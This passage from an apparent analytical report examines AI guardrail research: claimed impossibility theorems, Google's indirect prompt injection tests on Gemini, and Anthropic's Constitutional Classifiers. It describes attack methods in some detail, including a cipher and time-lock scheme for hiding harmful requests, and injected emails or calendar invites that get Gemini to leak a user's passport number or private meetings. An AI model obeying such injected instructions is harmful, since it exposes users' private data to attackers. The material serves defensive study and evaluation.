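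Now suppose that the checker could verify this statement for at least one prompt. Vassilev describes a program that would find such a prompt by searching through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, starting with the shortest. When the checker accepts a proof that every program for x is longer than n, the search program outputs x and stops. Only the number n changes from one version of this program to another, and writing n down takes about log₂ n bits. The program's length is therefore about

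$$c+\log_2 n$$

where c is the length of the fixed part. Suppose c is 10,000 bits and n is 1,000,000. The search program is then about 10,020 bits long. If it ever stopped, it would have output x, even though the checker had just verified that every program for x is longer than 1,000,000 bits. A checker that accepts only true statements can't do this, so the search never stops. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any prompt at this n, although the statement is true of infinitely many. In Vassilev's notation, some truth T satisfies

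$$C_\Pi(T,p)\neq 1\quad\text{for every proof }p.$$

He concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy".

### The version for finite context windows

A real model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. This makes the forbidden set finite, so Vassilev considers two cases. If programs of n bits or fewer can output only some of the forbidden prompts, the statement is true of the rest, and the same search leads to the same contradiction. If those programs can output all of the forbidden prompts, the statement is false for all of them. Vassilev treats the theorem as satisfied in this case too, because no proof passes the checker. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify, and these statements are false, so the checker ought to reject them.

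Unlike in the ideal version, n can't grow without limit here. Any prompt can be output by a program that contains it, so the statement is false once n is somewhat larger than the length of the longest prompt. At four characters per token and eight bits per character, a million-token context window holds 32 million bits, so n = 1,000,000 would still work.

A finite forbidden set also means that a perfect guardrail exists in principle, namely a complete list of forbidden prompts. Nobody could write that list, and Vassilev notes that the Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every string that fits in a modern context window. This is a good reason to expect gaps in any guardrail, but it depends on the number of possible strings, not on Gödel's theorems.

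### Does the theorem apply to guardrails?

Nobody seems to have published a criticism of the proof, so the objections here are this report's own analysis. Help Net Security repeated the claim the day after NIST's announcement, in an article titled *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

The main problem is that the unprovable statement in Vassilev's proof is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, not about whether the prompt is forbidden. A guardrail doesn't need to compute that length. When Vassilev introduces the checker, however, his example of a truth is that a prompt violates the policy.

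All of Vassilev's theorem holds for a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". The forbidden set is infinite, and for large n the checker can't prove, for any forbidden prompt, that every program that outputs it is longer than n. Yet a one-line filter that looks for the word blocks every forbidden prompt and allows all others. Real policies are much harder to enforce because they concern what a prompt means, but Vassilev's proof doesn't use that difference.

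Another problem is that the search program must contain a procedure for identifying forbidden prompts, because it goes through all of them up to each length. With the unlimited computing power that Vassilev assumes, the same procedure placed in front of the model would be a perfect filter. Searching through all prompts, forbidden or not, would repair the proof, but the theorem would then apply equally to harmless prompts, and the argument would no longer depend on the policy.

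The conclusion is also false if taken literally. Vassilev told NIST that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". But a single rule that blocks every prompt is a finite set of guardrails, and no prompt can evade it. That rule would make the system useless, so a useful impossibility result must require the guardrails to let acceptable prompts through. Vassilev's definition of alignment includes this requirement, but his proof never uses it.

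Vassilev's method does show that a fixed checker can't verify every truth. He extends this in two further theorems to the scientific truths an AI system could prove, which is closer to what Gödel and Chaitin established.

### A cryptographic limit on weak filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) limit their theorem to useful filters, meaning those that accept innocent prompts with high probability. They also assume the filter runs much faster than the model, as most filters do to keep costs down, and can't inspect the model's weights while screening prompts.

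Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which a person can create quickly but can solve only through a long series of calculations. In the standard example, the creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The solution is

$$r^{2^t}\bmod n$$

which means squaring r a total of t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Someone who knows p and q can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent 2ᵗ to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, that remainder is 4, so the creator only has to calculate 2⁴ = 16. Everyone else has to square ten times to reach the same answer. Real puzzles use primes too large for anyone to recover from n, and cryptographers believe, without a proof, that extra processors don't speed up the squaring.

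The attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, so the attacker has a model write an innocent-looking prompt, using these bits in place of the random numbers. The target model recovers the bits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A fast filter can't solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it can't distinguish the disguised attack from an ordinary prompt. If it accepts 99.9% of ordinary prompts, it must also accept nearly 99.9% of the disguised attacks.

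This argument about filters is much better than Vassilev's, but it has limits. Ball and colleagues constructed the target model to look for hidden puzzles, whereas an ordinary chatbot would answer the innocent request. In the 2025 version, they accept that the model's behaviour may be contrived. In the peer-reviewed version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that a filter should work for every possible model because an outside body may have to filter models it can't inspect. That reply is stronger for a regulator than for a developer who trained the model.

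The theorem also requires a very large gap in speed between the model and the filter. If the model takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than about tᵋ steps, for some fixed ε between 0 and 1. If ε were one half, a model that took a trillion steps would defeat filters limited to about a million. A filter with a thousandth of the model's computation could take a billion steps, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. Ball and colleagues conclude that the resources devoted to safety "must match or exceed" those devoted to capability, but this is more than they prove.

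The theorem about prompts also does not rule out output filters, because the model's harmful answer appears in plain text. Ball and colleagues' separate theorem for outputs covers even filters that use more computation than the model. In that theorem, the answer contains a hidden puzzle, and the harm becomes apparent only to someone who spends a long time solving it. This could matter for a complicated plan whose consequences take years to emerge, but it is less relevant to a weapon recipe, which a filter can recognise directly.

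Ball and colleagues also ran small experiments with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard filter let through 34% of them in plain text and 88% when they were encrypted with a simple cipher. For Google's ShieldGemma, the rates were 79% and 92%. A cipher can easily defeat a small filter, but the model may still not give a harmful answer. Ball and colleagues give only two examples of the complete attack on a current commercial model.

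Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a related attack, in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used a cipher to get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. The article attributes the success to filters too weak to decode the message, but Ball and colleagues say the failed defences were part of the models themselves. Those models could decode the message, so a difference in computing power can't be the whole explanation.

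The cryptographic theorem gives some support to the view that developers shouldn't rely solely on a text filter that uses little computation. It doesn't support continual updating, because every fast filter, including any updated one, fails against the constructed model. Ball and colleagues instead recommend more computation for safety and access to the model's internals. Their result doesn't rule out adversarial training, or a probe that examines the model's activations after it has decoded a hidden request.

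### What NIST recommends

In its announcement of 9 June 2026, NIST contrasts a "one and done" approach to security with continuous monitoring and updating. In Vassilev's version of the continuous approach, red teams constantly try to find new adversarial prompts before attackers do, and developers update the guardrails against whatever the red teams discover. The organisation also limits the damage a successful attack can do and prepares to recover quickly, since it should expect some attacks to succeed.

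Searching for new attacks, updating defences and limiting damage all make sense without the incompleteness theorem. The search is worthwhile because nobody can list every possible attack in advance, and because adaptive attackers have repeatedly beaten defences that did well against older attacks. Updates make sense as soon as a known attack works. Limits on damage are useful for any system that fails occasionally, whether or not a perfect system could exist. In the announcement, Vassilev also argues that human language offers effectively limitless ways to hide a harmful intention, which is a more direct reason for constant work than the theorem.

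A valid proof could have shown that the search for prompts that defeat the guardrails never ends, however good the guardrails become. Without such a proof, a developer still has no way to know when the search is complete. Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't give attackers a method for constructing a successful prompt. For the same reason, it can't help a red team find one.

### Making attacks cost more than they yield

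Vassilev aims to make finding new attacks require so many resources that attackers give up. He compares this with zero-day exploits in ordinary software, which use flaws the defender doesn't yet know about. Finding and using such flaws has often taken the resources of a state.

For an attacker who wants money, the aim can be written as a simple comparison. An attack pays on average if

$$\frac{c}{p}<kV$$

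where c is the cost of one try, p is the chance that a try succeeds, V is the yield each time the attacker uses a working attack, and k is the number of uses before it stops working. If tries are independent, c/p is the average cost of finding an attack.

Suppose each try costs $5 and one in 400 succeeds, so a working attack costs $2,000 to find. If the attacker can use it 50 times at $300 a time, it yields $15,000. Stronger defences alone would make this unprofitable only if they cut the success rate below one in 3,000. If the developer fixes the weakness after five uses, the yield falls to $1,500 and the attacker loses money. Limiting the damage to $30 per use has the same effect. Quick repairs and limits on damage can therefore deter attackers even when the success rate stays the same.

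NIST doesn't estimate these costs, but the tests described earlier suggest that searching is still cheap. The search that Chen, Peng and colleagues released costs under $2.50 per scenario, and the sixfold increase in tries seen with MetaSecAlign would raise that to about $15. Attacking a real product would cost more if the company detected failed attempts and closed accounts.

One company can't control all the terms in the comparison. Vassilev warns that an attack on one system often works soon afterwards on others with the same weakness, so k can stay high after the first company has fixed its own product. Some attackers also don't want money. Someone seeking instructions for a biological weapon may need only one success, and quick repairs come too late to prevent it. Finding an attack has to cost such a person more than they can afford, whatever the attack would yield.

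NIST's three elements don't include retesting the model and guardrail together after each update, but without that test the developer can't tell whether the update made attacks harder.

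## Gemini: adversarial training combined with outside defences

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a small test of this kind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The team attacked Gemini 2.0 with and without various outside defences. The company trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked, and the team then attacked the new model with and without one of those defences. Two team members, Milad Nasr and Chawin Sitawarin, also worked on the retest of twelve published defences later that year.

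Google has released several newer models since, so the success rates don't describe its current ones. Shi and colleagues tested the model without the extra guardrails in Google's products. Unless stated otherwise, the rates are for Flash, a less powerful version of Gemini than Pro.

### How an email or a calendar event can leak private data

Suppose a user has typed a passport number into a conversation with Gemini and later asks for a summary of the latest email. Gemini calls a function that fetches the email, so the model's context now contains both the email's text and the passport number. If an attacker wrote the email, it may contain an instruction to send the number to the attacker's address. Gemini can also call a function that sends email, and the attack succeeds if Gemini uses it to send the attacker the number. In the calendar version, the attacker shares an event with the user,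 and the hidden instruction is to copy the number into the event's description.

The attacker controls only the email or the event. They may guess what the user will ask, but they don't know the secret or the rest of the conversation. The best injected text is therefore the one that works most often across many conversations:

$$x_{adv}^{*}=\arg\max_{x_{adv}}\;\mathbb{E}_{d_{priv},\,x_{user}}\Big[\mathcal{A}\big(M(x_{user},\,d_{priv},\,x_{adv}),\;d_{priv}\big)\Big]$$

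Here x_user is the user's request, d_priv the private data, x_adv the injected text and M the model. 𝒜 is 1 if the model's output calls the attacker's chosen function with the private data in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. Finding one injected text that works across all conversations is harder than finding one that works in a single conversation. Shi and colleagues focused on the harder problem because an attacker who solved it could send the same email to many people.

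The attacker can't see real conversations, so they practise on invented ones. Shi and colleagues generated 2,000 conversations for each scenario, developed the attacks on some of them and measured success on 500 others. The attack success rate is the share of those 500 in which the best injected text obtained the secret. The researchers chose the best text by its score on the same 500, which favours the attacker, but only slightly because each method produced fewer than 20 candidates. These rates aren't comparable with those from the retest of twelve defences, where the evolutionary search could write a different injection for each scenario.

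### The attacks Google runs against each version

Shi and colleagues built three programs that search for effective prompt injections. In the Actor-Critic attack, one language model writes an injection and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the attacker's function call. Beam Search starts from a plain request for the data and appends random tokens, keeping those that raise this probability.

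TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, works without access to probabilities. An attacking model places the instruction in invented scenarios and tries them on Gemini. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the program scores a failed one by how many edits would turn Gemini's output into the desired function call. A fourth program, Linear Generation, rewrites successful injections into thousands of variants, mainly for training.

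Shi and colleagues tested twelve scenarios, combining three kinds of secret, two text formats and two tools. With no defence around Gemini 2.0, at least one program succeeded more than 70% of the time in every scenario, and TAP exceeded 90% in nine. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to find. By repeatedly changing capital letters and deleting vowels at random, the team raised one weak injection's success rate from 4% to 32% on conversations not used to develop it.

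People found the first successful injections by hand but couldn't keep up with model development. Google DeepMind has therefore run the programs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini since early 2024.

### Eight outside defences around Gemini 2.0

To save computation, Shi and colleagues tested the outside defences in only one scenario, stealing a passport number through the calendar. For the static test, they reused injections developed against the undefended model. For the adaptive test, they ran the programs again with the defence in place. Each cell below gives the static success rate, then the adaptive one. The last column shows the highest rate in the row.

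| Defence | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| In-context examples | 46.2% → 59.8% | 34.4% → 66.6% | 67.6% → 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 18.0% → 82.4% | 13.0% → 64.8% | 75.2% → 82.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 53.0% → 31.2% | 17.6% → 4.8% | 77.4% → 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Warning | 5.8% → 8.4% | 0.2% → 0.0% | 1.2% → 10.8% | 10.8% |
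| Perplexity filter | 65.4% → 75.0% | 97.8% → 68.0% | 99.8% → 62.4% | 99.8% |
| Self-reflection | 44.2% → 54.6% | 21.2% → 66.2% | 18.0% → 26.0% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved data classifier | 68.2% → 5.0% | 0.4% → 14.8% | 37.6% → 10.8% | 68.2% |
| User instruction classifier | 0.2% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 0.4% → 3.0% | 3.0% |

The first four defences change what Gemini reads. One places in-context examples before the untrusted text, describing injection attacks and showing good and bad responses to them. Another is spotlighting, which in this version inserts a special token every eight characters of the untrusted text. Spotlighting appeared fairly effective against two of the static attacks, but the adaptive Actor-Critic attack raised the attack success rate from 18% to 82%. Shi and colleagues found that spotlighting works mainly by breaking up the injection's tokens, so they expect it to fail in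 languages such as Chinese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word.

In the paraphrasing defence, another language model rewrites untrusted text before Gemini reads it. This tends to remove the random tokens that Beam Search depends on, but a persuasive instruction in plain English can survive, and adaptive TAP succeeded 95% of the time.

The warning is an instruction not to reveal the user's private information, and it comes after the untrusted text. It did far better than the in-context examples, and Shi and colleagues attribute most of the difference to its position. In an earlier experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, the attack success rate was about 90% with examples in the system instructions, but 20% with a single example after the email. Placing examples after the email also made summaries of harmless emails worse.

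The other four defences try to detect an attack. The perplexity filter, set to flag 1% of harmless text, missed 98% of the Beam Search injections. Self-reflection prompts Gemini to check whether the retrieved text and its own draft response amount to an injection. The retrieved data classifier uses a separate model for a similar check. That model also reads the injected text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too.

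The user instruction classifier checks whether Gemini's proposed action plausibly follows from the user's request, without access to the retrieved text. If the user asked for a summary and Gemini proposes changing a calendar event, something has probably gone wrong. This was the strongest defence, with attack success rates no higher than 3%.

The classifier's task was easy here because the attacker wanted something obviously different from what the user had asked for. If a user asks Gemini to forward work emails, an injection that only changes the destination might get past the classifier. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. The warning could also prevent harmless actions, since users sometimes want an assistant to share private data with someone they trust.

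Against the retrieved data classifier, the Actor-Critic attack succeeded 68% of the time before adapting to the defence and 5% afterwards. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback. When a classifier blocks nearly every attempt, the search has little information about which ones came close. A real attacker could still use the old injections, so 68% is the better guide to the defence's weakness. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least as often as static ones in 16 of the 24 comparisons, and Shi and colleagues recommend reporting both results.

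### The same defence around different models

Earlier experiments tested several of the same defences on Gemini 1.5, and the results were often the reverse of those for Gemini 2.0. With spotlighting, static TAP attacks succeeded 0% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 8.6% on 1.5 Pro and 75.2% on 2.0 Flash. With paraphrasing, the rates were 40%, 36.4% and 77.4%. The tests differed in more than the model, since those on Gemini 1.5 involved email instead of the calendar and each model faced injections developed against it. But a team that relied on its Gemini 1.5 results for spotlighting would have badly overestimated the defence on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues conclude that each new version needs fresh tests.

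The perfect score on Gemini 1.5 Flash is also less impressive than it looks, because the model returned an empty response in 44% of those TAP attacks. An empty response stops the attack but also leaves the user without an answer. The researchers didn't see a large increase in empty responses to harmless emails.

A separate text classifier can behave differently when it is paired with a different model. On the same harmless emails, the retrieved data classifier raised false alarms in 82% of cases with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, probably because it read the model's response as well as the email, though Shi and colleagues don't test this. They attribute the high rates to the classifier's earlier training to detect harmful content, since the harmless emails were mostly advertising and other spam. In a separate test with genuine emails and a smaller Google model, the same kind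 of classifier raised no false alarms.

### How Google trained Gemini 2.5 on the attacks

The training data combined invented conversations, successful injections and safe responses. The conversations covered many tools, topics and kinds of private information. Shi and colleagues used TAP, Beam Search and Actor-Critic to find injections, then used Linear Generation to expand them into many thousands.

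The researchers used two of the outside defences to produce the safe responses. They ran each successful attack again with the warning in place and kept the response if the attack now failed. They then used the user instruction classifier to remove any response in which the model still tried to follow the injection. The remaining examples showed the model ignoring the attacker and doing what the user had asked, in roughly its usual style. Google fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these examples and added further adversarial training by reinforcement learning, which didn't need prepared responses.

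To test whether the training generalized to other tools, the researchers included the email function in training and left out the calendar function. They then ran all three programs from scratch against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate for stealing passport numbers from Gemini 2.0, then Gemini 2.5.

| Tool | TAP | Actor-Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | 99.8% → 53.6% | 66.2% → 40.8% | 74.8% → 4.2% |
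| Calendar (not in training) | 100% → 94.6% | 96.8% → 59.6% | 98.6% → 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced attack success by an average of about 47%, measured in percentage points (from 89% to 42%). The effect varied widely between attacks. Random tokens almost stopped working, even with the unfamiliar tool, while TAP still succeeded nearly every time in the calendar scenario. An attacker is free to choose TAP, so the training gave little protection in that scenario. TAP also found its best calendar injection after fewer queries, 2,160 compared with 4,320 before the training.

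Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust in the static test. The team replayed 1,799 prompts with injections developed against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that the adversarial training had left out. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues write that, without the adaptive tests, they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

TAP may have succeeded because the injections in the fine-tuning data stayed the same while the model changed. MetaSecAlign's training had the same fault. Chen, Peng and colleagues later got much better results by searching for new injections as training went on, although they worked with smaller models and different tests.

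The comparison also can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from 2.0 in many other ways and Shi and colleagues give no results for a version of 2.5 without the training. They suspect that 2.5's greater general ability partly offset the protection against natural-language attacks. If so, the training had a larger effect than the table shows.

Shi and colleagues' evidence on ordinary ability is limited in the same way. The trained model scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between answers from different models, which matched other leading models at the time. They conclude that adversarial training doesn't have to make a model worse. The score does rule out a drastic loss of quality, but it provides little evidence of whether Gemini 2.5 had become too suspicious of harmless instructions in emails, a more likely side effect of this training.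 The published results don't include a false refusal rate for such instructions.

### Do the gains add up?

Shi and colleagues published one test of the adversarially trained model with an outside defence, the warning. They used the calendar scenario and TAP, the hardest combination for Gemini 2.5 to resist.

| | No outside defence | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, with adversarial training | 94.6% | 6.2% |

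The two defences worked better together than either did alone. If each had cut the attack success rate by the same proportion with or without the other, the combined rate would have been 94.6% of 10.8%, or about 10.2%. The measured rate was lower, so the defences reinforced each other slightly. Most of the reduction came from the warning. Adding it to the trained model lowered the success rate by 88 percentage points, whereas replacing Gemini 2.0 with the trained model when the warning was already in place lowered it by fewer than five. Adversarial training added similarly little to most of the outside defences in the retest of twelve.

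However, the evidence that the two defences reinforce each other is weak. The difference between 10.8% and 6.2% is 23 conversations out of 500, and another run of TAP might find a better injection against either model. Shi and colleagues don't state whether they ran TAP again with both defences in place. If they reused injections developed against only one of them, the combination would look stronger than it is.

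Gemini 2.5 may also have been better at following the warning. In the experiments with Gemini 1.5, in-context examples cut the success rate of static Actor-Critic attacks to 15% on Pro but only to 89% on Flash, and Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to Pro's greater ability to use instructions. Testing Gemini 2.5 with the warning but without adversarial training would have shown how much of the gain came from the training.

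The warning is also an odd choice for testing whether two layers fail separately. It is text in the prompt, so it works only if Gemini follows it, and it had already been used to generate the safe responses in the training data. Testing the user instruction classifier instead would have been more informative because it runs on a separate model and never receives the injection directly. However, the highest attack success rate against the classifier on Gemini 2.0 was 3%, which would have left little room to measure a further gain.

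### Why a more capable model can be easier to attack

Carrying out an injected instruction takes some skill. Gemini has to find the passport number in a long conversation, put it in the right field and write a valid function call. While developing the attacks, Shi and colleagues often saw Gemini send the literal word "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the number. A model that followed instructions better would have completed the attack.

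This fits the results from successive Gemini versions. General ability improved dramatically from early 2024, but robustness to injections didn't keep pace, and versions that followed instructions better were occasionally easier to attack. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives mixed results. Actor-Critic and Beam Search succeeded less often against Gemini 2.0 Flash than against 1.5 Flash, while TAP's success rate rose by 16.2% from an already high level. Actor-Critic and TAP did worse against the smaller Flash-Lite, which the report attributes to its lower capability rather than greater resistance.

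Greater capability can also help the defender. When asked to check for injections by self-reflection, Gemini 1.5 Flash detected 65% of those produced by the Actor-Critic attack, and 1.5 Pro detected all of them. Shi and colleagues also cite early evidence that capable models resist attacks better when they reason about them deliberately. A more capable model can be better at recognising injections but also at carrying them out, and these experiments don't show which effect will be larger in the next version. A low attack success rate against a weak model is therefore poor evidence of how often attacks will succeed against its successor, even if the attacks and guardrails stay the same.

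### Why Google doesn't rely on training alone

The same three programs supplied the seeds for the training injections and the attacks for the final tests, so even when TAP succeeded with the calendar, it was using a kind of attack that Gemini 2.5 had trained on. Shi and colleagues expect some protection against other methods but call the amount "unquantifiable" because nobody knows what those methods will be.

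Shi and colleagues also tested only simple attacks. Each injection was meant to trigger a single extra function call, mostly through English text, whereas Gemini can chain many calls and also handles images, audio and video. They caution that the warning and the classifiers probably fit this simple setting too closely. They recommend defences at every level, including designs such as CaMeL, which treats the model as an untrusted component and has the surrounding system limit what it can do.

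That advice is sound, though the results don't prove that training must always fail. They show that the 2025 training was insufficient.

### Later Gemini models

Google DeepMind described Gemini 2.5 as its most secure model family to date in *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). Its more recent documents make it hard to tell how much has improved since. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) mentions automated red-teaming for security and describes jailbreaks as an open research problem, despite some progress since Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card from July, reports stronger safeguards against jailbreaks and small changes in content-safety scores. Neither card gives a success rate for indirect prompt injection.

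A flaw disclosed in January 2026 closely resembled the calendar scenario. According to The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026), researchers at Miggo Security hid an instruction in a calendar invitation. When the user later asked an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini summarised their private meetings in a new event, which the attacker could read in many company calendars. Google has fixed the flaw. The attack worked on the product despite whatever guardrails surrounded it, so the danger extends beyond tests of the model alone.

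*How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, an undated Google post, has since described more checks on what Gemini does. Classifiers scan web pages, emails and files before the model plans its next step, and the model itself looks for injections. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which links it can open. Before Gemini changes anything on a website or in a connected app, a separate agent compares the proposed action with the user's request and the steps so far, and asks the user to confirm actions with serious consequences. This check resembles the user instruction classifier, the best of the eight defences in 2025. Google also turns its red team's discoveries into automated tests that run continuously as models and tools change. The post gives no success rates.

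*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), a post by Adam Gavish of Google's security team, describes how Google updates these defences. Google keeps a central catalogue of attacks from human and automated red-teaming, outside researchers it rewards, and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new and assign it to a team. A program then generates variants, which Google uses to retrain its classifiers, rewrite the instructions for its language-model checks and train Gemini itself. In urgent cases, engineers can block a known attack by changing a configuration, which is faster than retraining.

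Google also simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without each updated defence. This is the right comparison to measure what a guardrail adds to the current model. Gavish reports that training has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but gives no figures for either claim.

The shared catalogue helps Google respond quickly, because one discovery can improve both the model and the guardrails. It could also make both more likely to miss the same attacks. If a type of attack is missing from the catalogue, neither the model nor the classifiers will have been trained on it, and variants of known attacks won't reveal the gap. Restrictions on links and confirmation of risky actions are more likely to help in that case, since they don't depend on recognising the injection.

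## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers from 2025 to 2026

Google has published few success rates for Gemini's guardrails, but Anthropic has published far more about one of its own, a set of classifiers meant to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the first version in early 2025 and, in January 2026, a version that uses much less compute, and it paid outsiders to attack both.

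The classifiers are aimed mainly at universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on nearly every question. Making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a beginner who can't check the answers needs reliable detail at every step. An attack that extracts a single answer is therefore much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For chemistry, the allowed content includes school-level explanations and the properties of household products, while the blocked content includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

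A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers in each category. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, rewording them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give a language model descriptions of known attack techniques and have it write new attacks. They fine-tune an input classifier and an output classifier on all this material. At each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

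Sharma and colleagues found that the list of allowed content was essential for limiting false refusals. A classifier trained only on examples of forbidden chemistry could learn to block anything that resembles chemistry.

To meet a new threat, the team edits the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers. A rule can describe a method of attack as well as a topic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, describes an early version of the training data in which the forbidden content included teaching the model a new cipher. The team can use one such rule to generate many examples that no attacker has tried yet, whereas a guardrail retrained on individual attacks as they arrive learns only from what attackers have already tried. Someone still has to notice the threat and describe it before the team can generate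 examples.

### The bounty and the public challenge of 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find. They invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions for a reward of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

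None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Under a stricter rule that required answers about as detailed as the unguarded model's, the most successful participant got answers to six, even after combining all of their attacks. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a fully detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, they would get all ten 0.6% of the time.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, so it wasn't usable as a product. For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of about 19 conversations that was not statistically significant. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In an automated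 test, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The thousands of hours of human attacks had tested the prototype, not this later version with far fewer refusals.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system guarded against chemical-weapons questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to break it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that. Anthropic judged one of the four attacks to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. It paid the four participants a total of $55,000.

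Two features of the challenge helped the attackers. An automatic grader scored each answer immediately, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they work. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate accounts that keep triggering the classifiers and fix any weaknesses it found.

Bounties can reveal faults that a test of the classifier alone would miss. One report to the first programme seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. An update to the surrounding code can therefore weaken the defence even if the model and the classifier stay the same.

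Participants also respond to the payment rules. Many of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that gained points through volume. Because the bounty required only half the full detail, participants had little reason to improve an attack beyond that level.

### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Attackers later got past the first design by scattering their requests and disguising the answers. Cunningham and colleagues found that two such attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of expert-level science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The attacker therefore gets worse advice, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

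The exchange classifier that replaced the original pair needed no special training: the researchers ran the standard input classifier on the answer as well as the prompt. A request split into pieces becomes easier to detect once the model starts answering, because the model often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier already blocks.

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair, because a larger model now read every answer. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, to screen all traffic and pass on roughly a tenth. If its cost is also a third, the total is

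$$\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{10}\times 1\approx 0.43$$

of the cost of using the larger classifier on everything. The first stage can afford many false alarms, because a flag there only leads to a second check. The whole system became 5.4 times cheaper to run. A more efficient second-stage classifier accounted for a factor of three, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade and other changes.

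A cascade also gives attackers a new target. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that if an attacker gets the weaker classifier to label a prompt harmless, the stronger one never checks it.

### A probe that scores every token

In the final version, a linear probe on Claude's own activations replaces the small first-stage classifier. At each token t, it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

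$$p_t=\sigma\left(W^{\top}\psi_t+b\right)$$

Here ψ_t is the list of the model's activations at that token from all its layers, W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the score into a probability. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 3 model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

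A single odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless answer. During training, the researchers therefore average the scores over the last M tokens:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k}+b\right)$$

Averaging over about M = 16 tokens gave the best results. Suppose one token scores +8 and the 15 before it score −2 each. Without smoothing, the probe's estimated probability of harm would be almost 100%. With smoothing, the average score is −1.375, which lowers the estimate to about 20%. At runtime, the system uses a moving average that combines each new score with the previous average, so it needs to store only one number.

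Training has another difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a simple training method would push the probe to treat those as suspicious too. The researchers give each token this weight in the loss:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

With τ = 1, the value used in the paper, a token with a smoothed score of +4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4. In a harmful exchange, the probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless, provided that it gives the harmful part a high score later. In a harmless exchange, nearly all of the penalty falls on the token with the highest score, where a false alarm would occur.

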